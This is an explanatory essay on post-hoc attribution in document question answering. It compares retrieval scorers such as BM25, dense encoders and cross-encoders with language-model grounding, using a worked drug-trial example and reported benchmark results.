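# Can a language model check an answer against its source document? Post-hoc attribution as grounding or as retrieval

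## What is being asked when an answer is traced back to a document?

Post-hoc attribution is the task of finding the parts of a source document that support a finished answer. It is usually applied to question answering over documents, where a person uploads a contract or a research paper and asks a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) a question about it. The model's answer is fluent but sometimes includes claims that the document does not contain, an error called hallucination. To catch these errors, the reader has to check the answer against the source. An attributor, the system that performs attribution, makes this check faster by pointing to particular sentences.

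Tracing an answer back to a document can be treated as retrieval and mapping or as grounding. In the retrieval approach, a system scores every passage for its similarity to the answer, then links the answer to the highest scorers. In the grounding approach, a language model is given the question, answer and document together and identifies from context which passages support the answer. Ramu, Goswami and colleagues drew this contrast in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (2024). They objected that the field had come to see attribution as retrieval and mapping, although a reader must often infer the link between answer and evidence from the document as a whole. Whether either approach checks an answer depends on what the task requires.

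### The task, and a small example

Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan (2024) gave the formal definition of the task in *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension*. The input is a question Q, a document split into sentences s₁, …, sₙ, and an answer split into sentences a₁, …, aₘ. For each aᵢ, the attributor returns a set Eᵢ of zero or more document sentences that support it. Ramu and colleagues use the same setup but split answer sentences further into information units, and the attributor looks for evidence for each unit.

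Suppose the question is whether a new drug helped older patients, and the document runs:

> [1] The trial enrolled 412 patients.
>
> [2] The drug did not reduce mortality in the full group.
>
> [3] Among those over 65 who took it, deaths fell from 20 to 12 per hundred.

The answer is a single sentence: "The drug reduced mortality in older patients by 40 percent."

Sentence [3] provides the evidence, since it gives the age group, the deaths and both figures. It does not contain the number 40, which the reader has to calculate: (20 − 12) / 20 = 0.4, a fall of 40 percent relative to the starting rate. The absolute fall is 8 deaths per hundred patients, so the answer is correct only as a statement about relative reduction, which is how most people would read it. Sentence [3] also refers to the drug only as "it", so without [2] a reader would learn only that deaths fell among people who took something.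 The correct set is therefore [2] and [3], even though [2] alone looks like evidence against the claim. The answer shares "drug", "reduce", "mortality" and "patients" with [2] but no content words with [3], so a retriever, a system that ranks passages by their similarity to a query, could easily miss [3].

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in an answer about food labelling. The source sentence begins with "They", so *LAQuer* requires the cited evidence to include the words that identify "they" as consumers. It also rewrites the piece of the answer being checked so that it makes sense on its own, a step called decontextualisation.

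### Support is not truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a test of support that later work often returns to. A claim s is attributable to source passages P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s". The claim must be a standalone proposition, meaning that a hearer can interpret it knowing only when it was made. "He was 25 years old" does not meet this requirement, so Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to a paraphrase with the same truth conditions, "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

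The test allows inference. The passage behind the Harrison claim gives a date of birth and the month of the album's release, so the reader has to do the subtraction. In another of their examples, the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, which support a total of 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. They list this as a hard case because the reader also has to know that the three films make up the trilogy. The 40 percent in the drug answer is easier because it takes only one subtraction, one division and no outside facts.

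In other respects the standard is strict. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject an output if any part of it failed, and to count misleading wording, slightly altered details and missing context as failures. If the question had been whether the drug works at all, an answer that mentioned only older patients would hide the disappointing result in [2], and a careful annotator might well reject it. A strict annotator might also object to "reduced", because it asserts a cause and [3] records only a fall in deaths. Rashkin and colleagues handled borderline cases by asking five annotators and taking the majority view.

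None of this settles whether the claim is true. AIS excludes judgments of fact by design and leaves source quality to a separate evaluation. If the trial report misprinted 18 deaths per hundred as 12, the answer is false, but [3] still supports it. If the answer added that the trial took place in Denmark, that might be true even though nothing in the document would support it.

False claims with good support occur in practice. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with quotations from web pages. On TruthfulQA, an adversarial set of questions, they found that it could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". Yet their rating instructions blurred the distinction between support and truth.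 Raters were to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false, although such knowledge is irrelevant under the AIS test. The percentage of "supported" answers can therefore measure different things in different studies.

### Scoring an attributor

Once people have marked the correct sentences, three numbers describe how an attributor did. Precision is the share of the returned sentences that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct sentences that the attributor returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low. For the drug answer:

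| Sentences returned | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if annotators had marked only [3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3] | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| [2] | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| [2], [3] | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| [1], [2], [3] | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An attributor that returns only [2] scores the same as one that returns only [3], because F1 gives each sentence equal weight, but a reader sent to [2] would conclude that the answer was wrong. The score also depends on how annotators treat pronouns. If they had marked only [3], the attributor that found both sentences would lose a third of its score, as the last column shows.

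The F1 formula does not work when the correct set is empty, so *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) gives a score of 1 if the attributor returns nothing and 0 otherwise. The paper also finds F1 too rigid where models write their own answers, since an answer can differ from the reference answer and still cite evidence that supports it. In those cases it uses a support checker, a model that decides whether a passage supports a claim, and reports the share of statements that pass. F1 can also be too rigid when the answer is fixed, because a document may contain the same fact twice and annotators may have marked only one instance.

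In the test data that Sancheti and colleagues assembled from the output of AI search engines, a document has about 130 sentences, of which an average of 1.6 are correct attributions for a given answer sentence. An attributor that always returned four sentences could therefore average at most 0.40 precision on that data, however good its ranking. Ramu and colleagues report retrievers' scores separately for the top one, two and four sentences. They report a single score for each language model, because the models are prompted for only highly relevant evidence, with no set number of sentences.

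"Recall" also has a second meaning in this literature. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses recall in this second sense when it repeats the finding that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the statements from four such engines. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this measure coverage and uses "recall" for the share of all valid sources that a system finds. Under those definitions, an answer with one good citation for each statement has full coverage, but its recall can still be poor if the system missed other valid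 sources.

### Before, during or after the writing

A system can look for its sources before, during or after writing an answer. In retrieve-then-read, also called retrieval-augmented generation, it retrieves passages first and the model writes from them. In generation-time citation, the model produces citations together with the text. In post-hoc attribution, the system looks for sources once the answer is finished. Retrieving first does not exclude the other two. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) points out that standard retrieval-augmented generation supplies no references by itself, so the system still has to add them at some stage.

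Schreieder and colleagues survey 134 papers. Among the approaches that draw on external evidence, 58 percent retrieve it before writing, 18 percent search for it afterwards, 20 percent use evidence the user puts in the prompt, and 4 percent retrieve while writing. Their label for the first group, "post-retrieval", can be confusing because it describes when the model writes, not when it retrieves. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses "post-hoc" more narrowly, for methods that trace sources through a model's internal signals.

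Ramu and colleagues point to "opaque" models such as ChatGPT as a reason to trace an answer after it is written. Customers who use a model through a commercial interface see little besides its text. They can't access the gradients and attention weights that some tracing methods need, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes. But anyone can compare a finished answer with a document. Companies also already run pipelines that answer questions well, and Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* that making those pipelines cite as they write often means rebuilding much of them.

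People also edit answers. If an editor changes "30 percent" to "40 percent", the old citation stays attached to the new number, and only a new comparison with the document will show whether the citation still fits. Post-hoc attribution can make that comparison because, as Worledge and colleagues observe of corroborating sources in general, the correct set of sources does not depend on which model produced the text. The text could also have been written by a person. Hirsch and colleagues add that no system can predict which detail a reader will doubt, and they let readers highlight the words they want to check. These checks require a second round of computation.

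It is less clear whether adding citations after the answer is written makes them less accurate. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets. On ALCE, a question-answering benchmark, the more elaborate post-hoc method covered 75 percent of the correct citations, against 37 percent for its generation-time counterpart. It also scored 42 percent against 21 for correctness, which the paper defines as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, generation-time citation reached 94 percent correctness with only 27 percent coverage, while post-hoc citation reached 75 and 74. The FEVER figures are puzzling because a harmonic mean of 94 percent requires recall of at least 89 percent. Coverage must therefore measure something other than recall, though the two definitions read almost alike.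 The methods also differ in much more than timing.

Buchmann and colleagues got mixed results on long documents. GPT-4 averaged 60 on their measures of evidence quality when it cited while writing and 47 when a separate step found the evidence afterwards. Mistral, a much smaller model, averaged 26 when it cited while writing and 46 with the separate step. That step used conventional retrievers and no language model, so GPT-4's lower score is evidence against retrieval after writing but does not test grounding after writing.

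### Three questions under one word

"Attribution" can mean asking which passage supports a claim, whether any passage supports it, or which passage caused the model to write it. These three questions have different answers in the drug example.

The causal question, whether a source influenced the answer, belongs to a separate tradition. Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that agree with an output, from contributive attribution, which finds the training data that influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction for documents that a system has retrieved. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital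 of Germany may answer from that knowledge and then cite a page that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues describe citations added after the fact as "unfaithful to the model by design".

A document can support a claim without having caused the model to write it, and the reverse is also possible. A model may have been trained on reports of the drug trial and produced "40 percent" without using [3], even though [3] supports that answer. Or a model may divide 12 by 20, fail to subtract the result from 1, and write that the drug reduced mortality by 60 percent, a claim that [3] caused but does not support. Telling these cases apart takes an experiment, such as deleting [3] and asking again.

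The difference between asking which passage supports an answer and asking whether any passage does is easier to miss, and it matters more to someone who wants to check an answer. For the 60 percent claim, the correct output is the empty set. A system that ranks sentences by similarity still has a top-ranked sentence, and unless it has a way to return nothing, it will attach that sentence to the wrong number just as it would to the right one. Common test data does little to expose this problem. For example, Sancheti and colleagues and Ramu and colleagues both take their correct sentences in the Citation Verifiability dataset from statements that annotators had already judged fully supported. A high F1 on such data is evidence that an attributor finds support where it exists, but not that it returns nothing where support is missing, which is what a reader checking the 60 percent claim needs.

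## How does attribution by retrieval and matching work, and where does it fail?

Attribution by retrieval works like a search engine. The answer sentence is the query, the sentences of the source document are the collection to search, and the designer chooses how many top results to keep. Sancheti and colleagues tested a scorer from each of the main families. BM25 counts shared words, GTR compares vectors, and MonoT5 takes the answer sentence and a document sentence as a single input.

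### Three ways to score a sentence

BM25 grew out of research on document retrieval in the 1970s and 1980s, which Robertson and Zaragoza describe in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (2009). For an answer sentence A and a document sentence s, it adds up a contribution from each word w in A:

> score(A, s) = Σ IDF(w) × tf(w, s) / ( tf(w, s) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |s| / L) )
>
> IDF(w) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

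Here tf(w, s) is the number of times w occurs in s, |s| is the length of s in words, and L is the average sentence length. A word that does not occur in s adds nothing to the score. Repeating a word raises the fraction towards 1, with smaller gains each time. The parameter k₁ controls how quickly the fraction approaches 1, and b controls how much the formula penalizes long sentences. Common settings are k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. It uses N, the number of sentences in the document, and n, the number that contain w.

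The "1 +" inside the logarithm comes from Lucene, a widely used search library. *Which BM25 Do You Mean?* (Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues, 2020) shows that Robertson's earlier formula lacks it, so that formula gives a negative weight to any word that occurs in more than half of the sentences. The choice of formula rarely matters in practice. *BM25S* (Lù, 2024) reports average scores between 39.5 and 39.9 out of 100 for five variants on a standard set of search benchmarks.

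The three sentences of the drug trial report have 5, 10 and 15 words, so the average length L is 10. Suppose the system strips word endings, so that "reduced" matches "reduce", and skips "the", "in" and "by" in the answer. Each word that the answer shares with the document occurs in only one sentence, so its IDF is ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.98. Sentence [2] has the average length, so each match there adds 0.98 × 1/(1 + 1.2) ≈ 0.446. A match in the shorter sentence [1] adds 0.98 × 1/(1 + 0.75) = 0.56.

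| Shared word | [1] enrolment | [2] no reduction in the full group | [3] deaths fell from 20 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 0 | 0.446 | 0 |
| reduce | 0 | 0.446 | 0 |
| mortality | 0 | 0.446 | 0 |
| patients | 0.560 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.56 | 1.34 | 0 |

BM25 ranks [2], which seems to deny the claim, first and a sentence about enrolment second. The sentence with the evidence comes last, with a score of zero. Keeping "the", "in" and "by" would widen the gap, with [2] scoring 2.08 and the others 0.83 and 0. The "not" in [2] has almost no effect because BM25 sums over the words of the answer, which don't include "not". Deleting it would raise the score of [2] from 1.34 to 1.38, because the sentence would be shorter. Sentence [2] does belong in the correct set, since it shows what "it" refers to in [3], but BM25 doesn't rank it first for that reason.

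Dual encoders were designed to get past exact wording. A model such as GTR converts each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and learns in training to give similar vectors to queries and the passages that answer them. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

> cos(a, s) = (a · s) / (‖a‖ × ‖s‖)

Vectors can match "deaths fell" with "reduced mortality", so [3] can score above zero. But the model computes each vector separately, so the vector for [3] has to summarise the sentence for any possible claim, and it contains no information about which drug "it" was.

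A cross-encoder such as MonoT5 takes the query and a document sentence together and outputs the probability that the sentence is relevant. It can relate "older patients" to "those over 65" directly, while comparing two separate vectors can do so only roughly. But the full model must run on every pair of texts, and none of this can be computed in advance, so search systems usually apply cross-encoders only to a shortlist.

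### Relevance is not support

All three methods estimate relevance. MonoT5, for instance, was trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with relevant passages. By that standard, [2] is a good result because it denies the claim, and a denial is normally relevant to anyone investigating the claim.

A passage that negates a claim can be highly relevant to it without supporting it. The NevIR benchmark tests whether scorers detect negation, using pairs of documents that differ only in a negation and two queries per pair, one matching each document. A scorer gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random ranking therefore scores 25 percent, while a scorer that ignores negation gets no credit because it ranks the same document first both times. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reran the benchmark and added newer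 models. TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, scored 2 percent. All but one of the dual encoders scored between 6 and 23 percent, and the exception reached 39. MonoT5 scored between 28 and 51 percent depending on its size, the best cross-encoder scored 65, and the best language model asked to order the documents scored 77.

In a later experiment, *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite documents so that each supported the opposite of its original claim, with as little other change as possible. Two recent dual encoders scored the original above the rewritten version in 56 and 52 percent of pairs, close to chance. BM25 did so in 69 percent of pairs, and in 84 percent where the edit changed less than 2 percent of the text. These results are weak evidence for word counting, because the queries were topics rather than claims, so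 neither version was a wrong result. BM25 scores also change when an edit adds or removes a query word or alters a document's length, regardless of meaning. The experiment is better evidence about dual encoders, whose scores for the two versions typically differed by only 0.01.

*Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) uses the term "Entailment Trap" for mistaking a shared topic for logical support. To work around this in biomedical question answering, it runs a separate search for contradicting evidence. BM25 fetches up to 1,000 candidates, and a filter keeps only sentences with an explicit negation such as "no evidence of". This may help find denials, but it would not help distinguish "40 percent" from "60 percent".

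Matching by similarity can also retrieve passages on the wrong subject. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, used 1,116 questions about the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, each with a reference answer that cites particular paragraphs. GTR retrieved 50 paragraphs for each question, and those cited in the reference answers had a mean rank of 37.4 among them, worse than the 25.5 expected from a random order. For one question about the disclosure of electronic data in criminal proceedings, eight of the top ten results were about freedom of expression and the media. They ranked highly because they shared words such as "criteria" and "disclosure" with the question.

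Elganayni and Saleh then trained a small cross-encoder to reorder the 50 paragraphs by their predicted influence on a language model's answer. The training data came from removing paragraphs from the model's input and measuring how much the probability of its answer changed. Reordering improved the mean rank of the reference paragraphs to between 11 and 12. The share of cited sentences supported by their citations, as measured by an entailment model, rose from 75 to 80 percent for one language model and from 73 to 76 percent for another. Agreement with the exact paragraphs in the reference answers stayed low, at an F1 of about 0.09 to 0.10.

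This result applies only indirectly to post-hoc attribution, because the query was the question and not a finished answer, which usually shares more wording with its evidence. The 50 candidates had also already passed one similarity test, so similarity was less useful for ranking them. Even so, a mean rank worse than chance is a serious failure. Elganayni and Saleh corrected much of it with another matching model, so the problem seems to have come more from the training target than from scoring passages.

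### Evidence that only works in combination

Ranking scores each sentence separately, but [2] and [3] support the drug claim only together. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this hurts rankings on 1,000 claims from three fact-checking datasets. It scores each ranking by how far down the list a reader must go to find sufficient evidence. A ranking scores 1 if the reader can stop as early as possible, 1/2 after one extra sentence, 1/3 after two, and so on.

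Ranking by vector similarity averaged 0.74 when a single sentence was enough, 0.39 when the reader needed two, and 0.19 when the reader needed three or more. An entailment model did worse, averaging 0.67, 0.12 and 0.05, even though entailment is much closer to support than similarity is. Alt and colleagues suggest that a sentence with only part of the evidence does not entail the claim, so the model classes it as neutral along with the irrelevant sentences. Partial evidence still scores some similarity because it shares the claim's subject.

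They also tried choosing sentences one at a time, comparing the claim with the average vector of the sentences already chosen plus each candidate. This raised the score for two-sentence evidence from 0.39 to 0.44 but did not improve the score for three or more sentences. Averaging vectors is a crude way to combine evidence, since the average of [2] and [3] does not capture that "it" means the drug.

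### A ranked list has no natural end

Retrieval also requires deciding how many results to show. In tests by Sancheti and colleagues, BM25 did best on the Verifiability data with one citation, with an F1 of 0.57 that fell to 0.37 with four. On Hagrid, a dataset with about three source passages per question, it did best with two citations, scoring 0.79 against 0.72 with one. Choosing a minimum score is no easier, because BM25 totals depend on how many words the answer contains and how rare they are, so a score of 1.34 can't be judged high or low on its own.

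One option is to rank the sentences and let the reader decide how many to read. Alt and colleagues gave five computer science students 100 claims to check. With a ranked list, the students reached the right verdict 94 percent of the time after reading an average of 2.5 sentences. With a fixed set of sentences, they were right 74 percent of the time and read an average of 3.9. The sample is small, and although language models produced both the rankings and the fixed sets, they did so by different methods, so the form of the output may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that an imperfect ranking can be more useful than an imperfect selection, because a reader who finds the first sentence insufficient can go on to the next.

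Neither solution helps when nothing in the document supports the claim, as with the 60 percent version of the drug answer. That version would get the same BM25 scores as those in the table above, because neither "40" nor "60" occurs in the document.

Longer documents make false matches more likely. Suppose each irrelevant sentence independently has a one in a thousand chance of resembling the claim closely enough to look like evidence. The chance of at least one false match is then about 0.3 percent with three such sentences and about 95 percent with 3,000.

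In *LMLineage*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) traced the output of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) back to the agents' inputs. Their simplest method matched each output sentence to the closest input sentence. A web page might supply 1,000 to 6,000 sentences and the user's prompt only two or three, so the closest match tended to come from the web page even when the prompt was the true source.

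*LMLineage* avoids this problem by choosing one candidate from each input before comparing inputs. It assigns a vector to every word and finds the window of text in each input that best matches the output sentence. To score a window, it finds the closest match in the window for each word of the output sentence, averages the similarity scores, and multiplies the average by the square root of the window's length. It then compares a vector for the whole output sentence with a vector for the best window from each input. Across three language models, this method identified the right type of source for 66 to 79 percent of sentences, compared with 41 to 57 percent for a method that compares the output sentence with every input sentence, and it was about 17 times faster.

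Windows also match better than whole documents, because a whole document's vector mixes the supporting passage with menus and other page clutter. For 84.5 percent of sentences, the best window was more similar to the output than the whole document was. BM25 did poorly here because the models paraphrased heavily.

The method reduces the effect of document length but cannot remove it, since a long page still offers more windows to choose from. The opposite error occurred in seven of ten simulated sessions, where the user's question matched the answer more closely than the intended web page did, presumably because an answer tends to repeat the words of its question. The main test is small, covering only 71 sentences from ten Chinese web questions, and Hou and colleagues labeled the sentences with help from a language model. The labels record where a sentence came from, not whether the source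 supports it. If an agent misquoted a web page, the system would be right to point to that page, but the reader would still have to spot the mistake.

### Adding sentences until the claim follows

Sancheti and colleagues built a system to handle both scattered evidence and fixed cut-offs. Their main test set came from the Citation Verifiability data, for which annotators had checked the citations of four AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). Where a citation fully supported a statement, the annotators also marked the supporting sentences on the web page. Sancheti and colleagues joined the cited pages for each question into one document, which averaged about 130 sentences, and left out answer sentences that an engine had copied directly.

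Their system, ADiOSAA, first uses ChatGPT to split an answer sentence into information units. An entailment model then looks for evidence for each unit in the following way:

1. Start with an empty list of evidence.
2. Add each remaining document sentence to the list in turn, and compute the probability that the combined text entails the unit.
3. Keep the sentence that gives the highest probability.
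4. Repeat, but stop when the best new sentence fails to raise the probability by more than 0.3.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that [3] alone gives the drug claim a probability of 0.55, while [1] and [2] give it almost none. The algorithm selects [3] first. Adding [2] clarifies what "it" refers to and raises the probability to 0.9, so the algorithm adds [2] to the list. Adding [1] doesn't change the probability, so the search ends with [2] and [3], the correct pair.

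This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best option at each step and never goes back. A document of 130 sentences has 2¹³⁰ combinations of sentences, far too many to test. A greedy search that selects two sentences and rejects a third needs only 130 + 129 + 128 = 387 runs of the entailment model.

The shortcut works poorly when no single sentence raises the probability much, because the first choice is then close to a guess and every later choice depends on it. The stopping rule also prevents the algorithm from adding sentences once the probability reaches 0.7, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the entailment model gave a probability of 0.75 based on [3] alone, the algorithm would stop without selecting [2]. For the same reason, it will usually miss a second statement of the same fact elsewhere in the document, even though annotators may have marked both.

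Sancheti and colleagues compared the full system with the three retrievers and with versions that lacked one or both of its components. These are the F1 scores on the Verifiability data:

| System | One citation allowed | Two allowed | Four allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.567 | 0.499 | 0.369 |
| GTR | 0.550 | 0.483 | 0.371 |
| MonoT5 | 0.593 | 0.522 | 0.389 |
| Full entailment system | 0.459 | 0.487 | 0.499 |
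| Without splitting the answer | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.411 |
| Without greedy selection | 0.317 | 0.284 | 0.276 |
| Without either | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.243 |

MonoT5 clearly outperforms the entailment system when each may return only one citation, but does clearly worse when each may return four. The main reason is that a retriever always returns as many citations as the limit allows, while the entailment system can stop early. Most answer sentences have only one or two supporting sentences, so MonoT5's precision drops from 0.70 to 0.28 as the limit rises from one to four. The entailment system's precision drops only from 0.55 to 0.48.

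Sancheti and colleagues take this as a sign that retrievers are good at finding one piece of evidence but fail on the second, and that their own entailment system is better at combining evidence. But with four citations, MonoT5 finds 76 percent of the correct sentences, while the entailment system finds 60 percent. MonoT5 also has the higher F1 with two citations. The entailment system's advantage is therefore mostly that it leaves out wrong sentences. Limiting MonoT5 to one citation gives an F1 of 0.593, higher than the entailment system's best, though a designer would need to know in advance that one citation suited the data.

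The stripped-down versions give better evidence that combining sentences helps. An entailment model that compares whole answer sentences with single document sentences scores only 0.243, less than half BM25's score with one citation. This fits the later finding by Alt and colleagues that entailment models overlook partial evidence. Greedy selection alone raises the score to about 0.41, and also splitting the answer raises it to between 0.46 and 0.50.

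Sancheti and colleagues also argue that greedy selection helps more when the system does not split the answer, because a whole sentence is more likely to draw on several document sentences. Their results support this for one citation, where the gain is 0.17 without splitting and 0.14 with it. With four citations, however, the gain is 0.17 without splitting and 0.22 with it, so it seems that single facts often draw on more than one document sentence too.

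The retrievers' high scores may be due in large part to the test data. Sancheti and colleagues note that the retrievers' success suggests the answers stay fairly close to the wording of their sources, even when sentences copied outright are excluded. The drug answer, which shares no content words with its main evidence, would be unusual in such data. On answers with more rephrasing and calculation, the retrievers would probably lose much of their lead on the first citation, though the entailment system might also do poorly.

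### What retrieval does well

Despite these faults, retrieval takes very little computation. Lù's version of BM25 computes in advance what each word contributes to each document's score, so it can answer a query by looking up those contributions and adding them. It handled between 12 and 1,196 queries per second on 15 standard collections, and the slowest collections to search contain millions of documents. Searching a single contract or research paper takes almost no time. Dual encoders need a neural network, but a system can compute the document's vectors once and reuse them for every later answer. Even a cross-encoder can be quick if it is small. The legal re-ranker scored 50 passages in about 80 milliseconds on one graphics processor, less than 1 percent of the time needed to answer the question.

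BM25 also always produces the same scores for the same answer and document, and those scores are easy to inspect. The table above, for example, shows which words put [2] at the top. The window search in *LMLineage*, by contrast, includes random steps. Before Hou and colleagues fixed the random seed, the share of sentences on which windows beat whole documents varied between 76 and 85 percent from run to run.

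Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval was the main driver of citation quality, whether a system added citations while writing the answer or afterwards. They compared whole citation systems, so their finding does not show that similarity is a good test of support. It does suggest that a system is unlikely to cite well if it fails to find the right passages.

A retriever also cannot invent a quotation, because it returns the position of a sentence in the document, though that sentence may be irrelevant. A language model that writes out its evidence may produce a sentence that isn't in the document. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a citation checker that uses a language model to find evidence, and the model sometimes shortens or paraphrases the sentences it returns. The checker therefore matches each one to a sentence in the source. It looks first for an identical sentence,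 then for a pair where either sentence contains the other, and finally for the source sentence with the most words in common.

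## What is the case for treating attribution as grounding, and did the first experiment support it?

Ramu and colleagues hold that attribution is a matter of "contextual semantic grounding", and that a language model is therefore a better attributor than a retriever. They state this thesis more than they argue for it, but remarks throughout their paper suggest the following argument:

1. Support is a relation of meaning. Whether a passage supports a claim depends on what the passage and the claim mean.
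2. What they mean often depends on the question, the rest of the answer and the rest of the document.
3. A retriever scores each pair of answer and passage in isolation.
4. A language model can read the question, the answer and the document together.
5. So attribution is better treated as grounding, with a language model doing the reading.

It is harder to say who holds the opposing view. Ramu and colleagues cite *An Encoder Attribution Analysis for Dense Passage Retriever in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Li, Ma and Lin, 2022), but that paper uses "attribution" to mean how much each of a retriever's two encoders contributes to its success. Sancheti and colleagues are a better example, since they write that attribution "could also be considered as an information retrieval task" and borrow that field's systems and measures. Treating attribution as retrieval and mapping seems to have been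 more a convenient working assumption than a position anyone defended.

### Support depends on meaning, and often on context

The AIS test defines support by meaning: a passage supports a statement if a hearer would affirm the statement "according to" the passage. In practice, however, wording can be a good guide to meaning. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* compared statements from four AI search engines with the sentences that annotators had copied from the cited pages as evidence. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of shared word sequences, the statements averaged 31, and Bing Chat's averaged 44, which indicates close paraphrase or copying. Engines that stayed closer to their sources also had more accurate citations, although four engines are too few to establish a trend. The Verifiability data come from these same answers, so an attributor can often detect support from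 wording alone.

There is good evidence that sentences depend on their surroundings. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to make single sentences from Wikipedia understandable on their own without changing the conditions under which they are true. Of about 11,000 sentences in the training data, 31 percent needed no change, 60 percent needed an edit, and the annotators judged 9 percent impossible to fix with small edits. One typical sentence reads "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". A reader can't use it as evidence without knowing that "their" refers to Croatia's football team and that the final was the World Cup's. In a pilot study, Choi and colleagues found news and literary writing much harder to detach from its context than Wikipedia.

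The missing context is sometimes far away in the document. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about papers on language processing. One question is about a paper's baselines, the simpler systems it uses for comparison. To answer it, a reader has to learn from one section that certain "context documents" are already ranked, and from another that the baselines choose among those documents. The question can also be necessary context. About 14 percent of QASPER's questions have a yes-or-no answer, and nobody can look for evidence of "Yes" without knowing the question.

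However, a system can supply context without having a language model read everything at once. It can rewrite each document sentence to stand alone, then run an ordinary search over the rewritten sentences. Choi and colleagues tried this and reported preliminary evidence that it made searching for answers more efficient. Dependence on context is therefore a strong argument against scoring raw sentences, but a weaker one against scoring in general.

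### Retrievers are less isolated than the argument assumes

The claim that retrievers score pairs in isolation fits BM25 and GTR well, but it fits cross-encoders such as MonoT5 only in part, because they take the answer and the passage as one input. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval* (Vast, Van Cooten et al., 2026) traced how information moves through three such models and found that it passes in both directions between query and passage through most of the network. The models match identical words in the early and middle layers, and words with similar meanings in context in the last layers. MonoT5 has a different architecture, so the details may not carry over, but it can also interpret each text in light of the other. However, its input doesn't include the rest of the document, and it was trained to predict relevance.

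Other retrievers use more context than a single passage. *Rank1*, by Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), points out that listwise rerankers, which order a whole list of passages at once, have access to all of them. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) trains a retriever whose passage vectors draw on context from the whole document. The three retrievers that Ramu and colleagues tested treat passages in isolation, but a designer could remove much of that isolation while keeping the basic method of scoring and ranking.

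The remaining premise, that a language model can read everything together, is true up to the limit on how much text the model accepts. But a model that can use context may not use it well, and it may do better than a retriever for reasons unrelated to context. For example, the Rank1 models are language models that write out their reasoning before deciding whether a passage is relevant, and they see only one passage at a time. In one of the training examples, the question is whether snow leopards change colour, and according to the passage, their base colour "varies" from grey to tan. The written reasoning is that this probably describes differences between individual animals, so the passage does not answer the question.

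On NevIR, the negation benchmark, the largest Rank1 model scored 70 percent, against 51 for the larger version of MonoT5. GPT-4o, which was given the competing documents together, also scored 70. A more recent reasoning model that was given them together reached 77, so comparing documents may still help. But much of the improvement over MonoT5 evidently came from judging a single query-document pair more carefully, which doesn't require access to the competing documents.

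### The task and the method

Under this thesis, the task is to find the set of sentences that supports the answer, as a reader would understand both in context. The thesis is also that a language model reading everything together will find that set more reliably than a system that scores passages.

Attribution does seem to be a grounding task, and the people who made the test data already treated it as one. The Verifiability annotators judged support in the context of the question and the full response, and the QASPER annotators had access to the whole paper. When Ramu and colleagues scored retrievers on these datasets, they measured how well matching reproduces judgments that people had made by grounding.

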